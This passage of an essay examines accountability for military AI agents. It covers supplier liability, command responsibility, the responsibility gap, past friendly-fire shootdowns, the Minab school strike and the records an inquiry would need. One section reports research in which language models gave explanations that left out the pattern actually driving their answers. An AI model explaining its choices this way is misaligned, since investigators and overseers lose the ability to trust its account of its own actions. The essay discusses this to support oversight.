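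*Supplier liability* is a claim for money against a company, and American law gives military suppliers a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter crash argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. A court would have to decide what counts as a precise specification for a language model, since nobody specifies in advance how the model will make choices such as which of two roads to take.

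### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit without orders. The commander must have had effective control of the subordinates, had the required knowledge of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The argument over what a commander must know to be held responsible goes back to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines in the Second World War. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1946. Critics objected that prosecutors hadn't shown he knew of the crimes, and that American attacks had largely cut him off from his troops.

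Later treaties spelled out what a commander has to know. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, it is enough that he had information from which he should have concluded that crimes were happening. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court also allows it to convict a military commander who "should have known". Either standard could apply to a commander who left reports of abuses unread, but the court's is more likely to apply to one who had no reports because he never asked for any. The United States has not joined either treaty.

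Command responsibility fits agents badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An agent can't commit one, and neither the bus drivers nor the staff meant to hurt anyone. The doctrine therefore wouldn't apply to the bridge, however careless the commander had been. He could still be guilty of an offence of his own, such as dereliction of duty, if he knew that the agent ignored damage reports and used it anyway.

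### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous systems can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can't be responsible for a machine they can't control, and that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered holding the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible, and rejected each. The programmer may have warned that the system would make mistakes, and the commander didn't choose the particular target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war someone must be responsible for each death.

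The best reply to the objection that commanders can't predict an agent's errors is that whoever fields a system is responsible for its risks. An officer who sends a convoy over an icy pass can't predict which lorry will slide off the road, but he still answers for sending it. Similarly, a commander who uses a route-planning agent knows it will sometimes be wrong, and he can ask how often it fails, set limits, or decide not to use it.

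This reply works well for the duty to account and for compensation, neither of which requires personal guilt, but less well for criminal punishment. If the agent had passed good tests and the commander had set sensible limits, imprisoning the commander would make him a scapegoat. There may then be nobody to punish, as when a properly inspected engine part breaks. This gap is much smaller than the one Sparrow describes, because a person is still responsible for most careless choices about an agent.

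The reply also assumes that one person or organisation fielded the system. In a joint force, several did.

### Four parties and one bridge

| Party | What it did | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Built and tested the agent | "We tested it on roads in good repair and said so." |
| Army | Held the report of the cracks | "We filed the report, and nobody asked us to send it to an agent." |
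| Land commander | Asked for the fastest road | "I assumed it checked the bridges." |
| Company | Supplied the model | "We don't control the data or the task." |

All four defences could be true. The engineers knew about the cracks, the Air Force's testers knew that the agent couldn't read Army engineering reports, and the land commander's staff knew that buses were going that way. Nobody knew all three facts. Criminal liability generally depends on what one person knew, so a prosecutor can't combine what the three groups knew to establish a guilty mind.

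The joint staff could prevent much of this by assigning duties before the operation. The officer who accepts the agent would sign a short statement of what it checks and what it doesn't. If the statement lists bridge damage as unchecked, the officer would have to find someone to check it. If nobody checks it, an inquiry could at least identify whose job it was to arrange the check.

In a coalition, responsibility may also be divided between governments. If a Canadian agent had supplied the route, Canada and the United States might each have to answer for their own part, and neither could compel the other's officers to testify.

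### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, including British, French and Turkish officers. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) examines the accident and the investigations that followed.

The fighters were searching a no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it, and their pilots didn't know that the helicopters were already there. The daily flight schedule gave no times for the Army's flights, only the words "as required". The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency, so they couldn't hear the fighter pilots talking about them. The helicopters were also sending an identification code meant for use outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did this, and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

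An Air Force radar plane was supposed to provide the missing information. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, and its equipment was receiving the signals that identified them as friendly. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but the crew didn't tell them about the helicopters. Each pilot then flew past once and had a few seconds to look, but was probably flying too fast and too far away to see the markings.

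The lead pilot thought the helicopters were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the accident board concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably take it as confirmation. An officer on the radar plane, who had the authority to stop the attack, testified that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

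The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only one, the supervisor of the controllers on the radar plane, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Most of the others, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

One person's mistake often weakened the case against another. The officer who investigated the radar plane's crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide, because the pilots' error was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman did face that charge, but the investigator in his case recommended dropping it because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, and so relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters.

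The Army considered action against one colonel, but its senior lawyer in Europe recommended against it, partly because the colonel was the only senior Army officer on a mostly Air Force staff and didn't know air operations well. The colonel had relied on other colonels who did.

In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff found that officers' performance records didn't reflect their failures. He barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and took action against three of the radar plane's crew. GAO didn't judge whether the penalties were right. It found no sign of improper pressure on the military justice process but couldn't rule it out, because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who made the decisions.

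The practical changes came much faster. Within 24 hours, commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily schedule. They tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. The Air Force later retrained and recertified all its radar-plane crews. Several of these fixes gave one service information that the other already had.

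### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot resembles an AI agent more closely than the fighters do, because its software classified what the radar detected and the crew had little time to disagree with it.

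The software misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

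Several links between the forces had also failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. They didn't have the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal had probably lost power without warning its crew. The procedures for aircraft returning to base didn't account for where the Patriots were.

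Command was also split between the air operations centre, which had tactical control of all air defence, and the land component commander, who had operational command of the Army's batteries. The British inquiry called for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations, but it didn't list the split in command as a cause.

In the Navy case, one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more convincing, until the operators were "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The account comes from a US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which notes that the summary didn't explain why the operators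 mistook a plane for a missile. Three AI agents that agree could mislead a joint staff in the same way.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine missiles. The board also found that Patriot and other air-defence systems lacked the links to share what they detected, which left a battery "very much alone".

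The crews may also have lost the skills they needed to catch a mistake. They had trained mainly to stop ballistic missiles for 12 years, and an Army briefing said some of their skills in tracking the wider air picture had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Nobody was punished for either shootdown. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's faulty identification equipment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed that fault as one of eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how its crews used it. In the Navy case, Central Command said only that discipline wasn't warranted, not that nobody was at fault.

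The British recommended testing each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and warning pilots if it fails. The Defense Science Board urged the Army to give Patriot operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war.

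A more recent accident within one service ended differently. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Here one officer commanded the ship, its sensors and its weapons, though a single case doesn't prove that blame is easier to assign within one service.

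### What an inquiry would need

The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot. Software agents could leave much better evidence, provided that someone sets up the records before the accident. For the bridge, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | What to keep | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, instructions, settings and permissions | Whether Wednesday's update changed how the agent picked roads |
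| Order | The original wording, who gave it, and how each agent restated it | Whether the commander or an agent put speed first |
| Data seen | A copy of everything the agent read, with its source and age | Whether any report of the cracks reached it |
| Messages | Everything the agents sent each other, including refusals and failed messages | Whether another agent warned about the bridge |
| Human interventions | Every approval, change and order to stop, and what was on the person's screen | Whether the officer who approved the route could see that it used the bridge |

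Records need to include the data itself, because a linked database may have changed by the time anyone looks. The services also need to synchronise their clocks. The wingman's case in 1994 depended on which of two radio calls came first. If the Army's clock is a minute ahead of the Air Force's, investigators may not be able to tell whether an order to stop the buses arrived before or after the agent sent them.

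Storage shouldn't be a big obstacle for text. If 50 agents each call a model 2,000 times a day and each call adds 40 kilobytes, the record grows by 4 gigabytes a day, which a ship can easily store until it has a good connection. Images and radar data would take far more space. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the record, and someone outside the unit under investigation should keep a copy.

The services should also agree on a data format. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because it was difficult to get American technical data in a format that British systems could use, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*. Companies can be another obstacle. In their Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. A contract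 could require the supplier to preserve the model after an accident and let investigators run it.

Investigators could then run the model many times on the same inputs, because its answers may vary. They can't repeat a person's decision this way. Suppose the model chooses the bridge in 80 of 100 runs, but in only two of 100 once they add the engineers' report. The missing report would then probably have mattered more than the wording of the order.

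People will still have to testify, and they may say less if they expect punishment. Air Force safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality for this reason. In 1994 the defense secretary replaced a safety investigation with an accident investigation, which allowed more to be made public. After an accident involving agents, both kinds of inquiry could use the same machine records while the safety investigators kept witnesses' statements private.

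### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

The agent's explanation of why it chose the bridge may not describe what produced the choice. Asking the agent would be quicker, and a language model will usually give a clear answer, but it generates that answer as new text.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then picked "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations, but an inquiry can't assume that they do.

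Human explanations have a similar weakness. On the day of the 1994 shootdown, the F-15 lead pilot said he had received a positive reply to one of his identification signals. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a glitch. Investigators had recordings from the radar plane but had to rely on the pilots' memories for the settings of the fighters' equipment. They never established why the pilots apparently received no lasting friendly reply.

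Investigators can still use an agent's explanation to decide where to look. If the agent says it chose the bridge because a map marked the bridge as open, they can check whether that map was in the data the agent read. Notes the agent wrote before the buses left are more useful than answers it gives afterwards, though even the notes may leave out what mattered.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, 123 of them children, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation in the Russian newspaper Ведомости. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

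No official inquiry appears to have publicly assigned responsibility for the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September.

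Those officials blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American coverage, the United States had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

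Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to perform. The missing connection also resembled the one in the bridge example, and even a perfect AI tool couldn't have used the 2019 note without access to it.

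The public accounts don't establish that AI caused the strike, because they don't show what Maven displayed, what the staff did with it, or whether any agent was involved. The headline of one partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates the findings, since the newsletter's own summary of Bloomberg's report also lists old intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts.

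The United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by late September, although 凤凰网 reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that it was American. The government could accept state responsibility and compensate the families while investigators determine which officer, database or company failed.

### Cuts to testing and civilian-harm work

Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide efforts to test major weapons and to assess the risk of harm to civilians. Both efforts could help prevent or explain such accidents.

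In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Pentagon said a review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of equipment to troops. It expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. That year the Pentagon also moved to close its civilian-harm office and cut back the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established by law. Hegseth has argued that the military should concentrate on lethality and loosen its rules of engagement.

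Speed is a fair concern, since troops can die waiting for equipment that works, and some of the testing office's work may have duplicated what the services already do. But the Air Force can test its route-planning agent and the Army its engineering database without either discovering that the agent can't read the bridge reports. Someone has to test the two together, and a Pentagon-wide office is better placed to insist on that than either service.

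The civilian-harm staff had a different job, which was to help commands learn from earlier strikes, keep track of where civilians were, and investigate reports of deaths. The public evidence doesn't show whether they would have caught the mistake at Minab. According to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg that staffing cuts contributed to the strike, but the Pentagon hasn't released the review that would show how.
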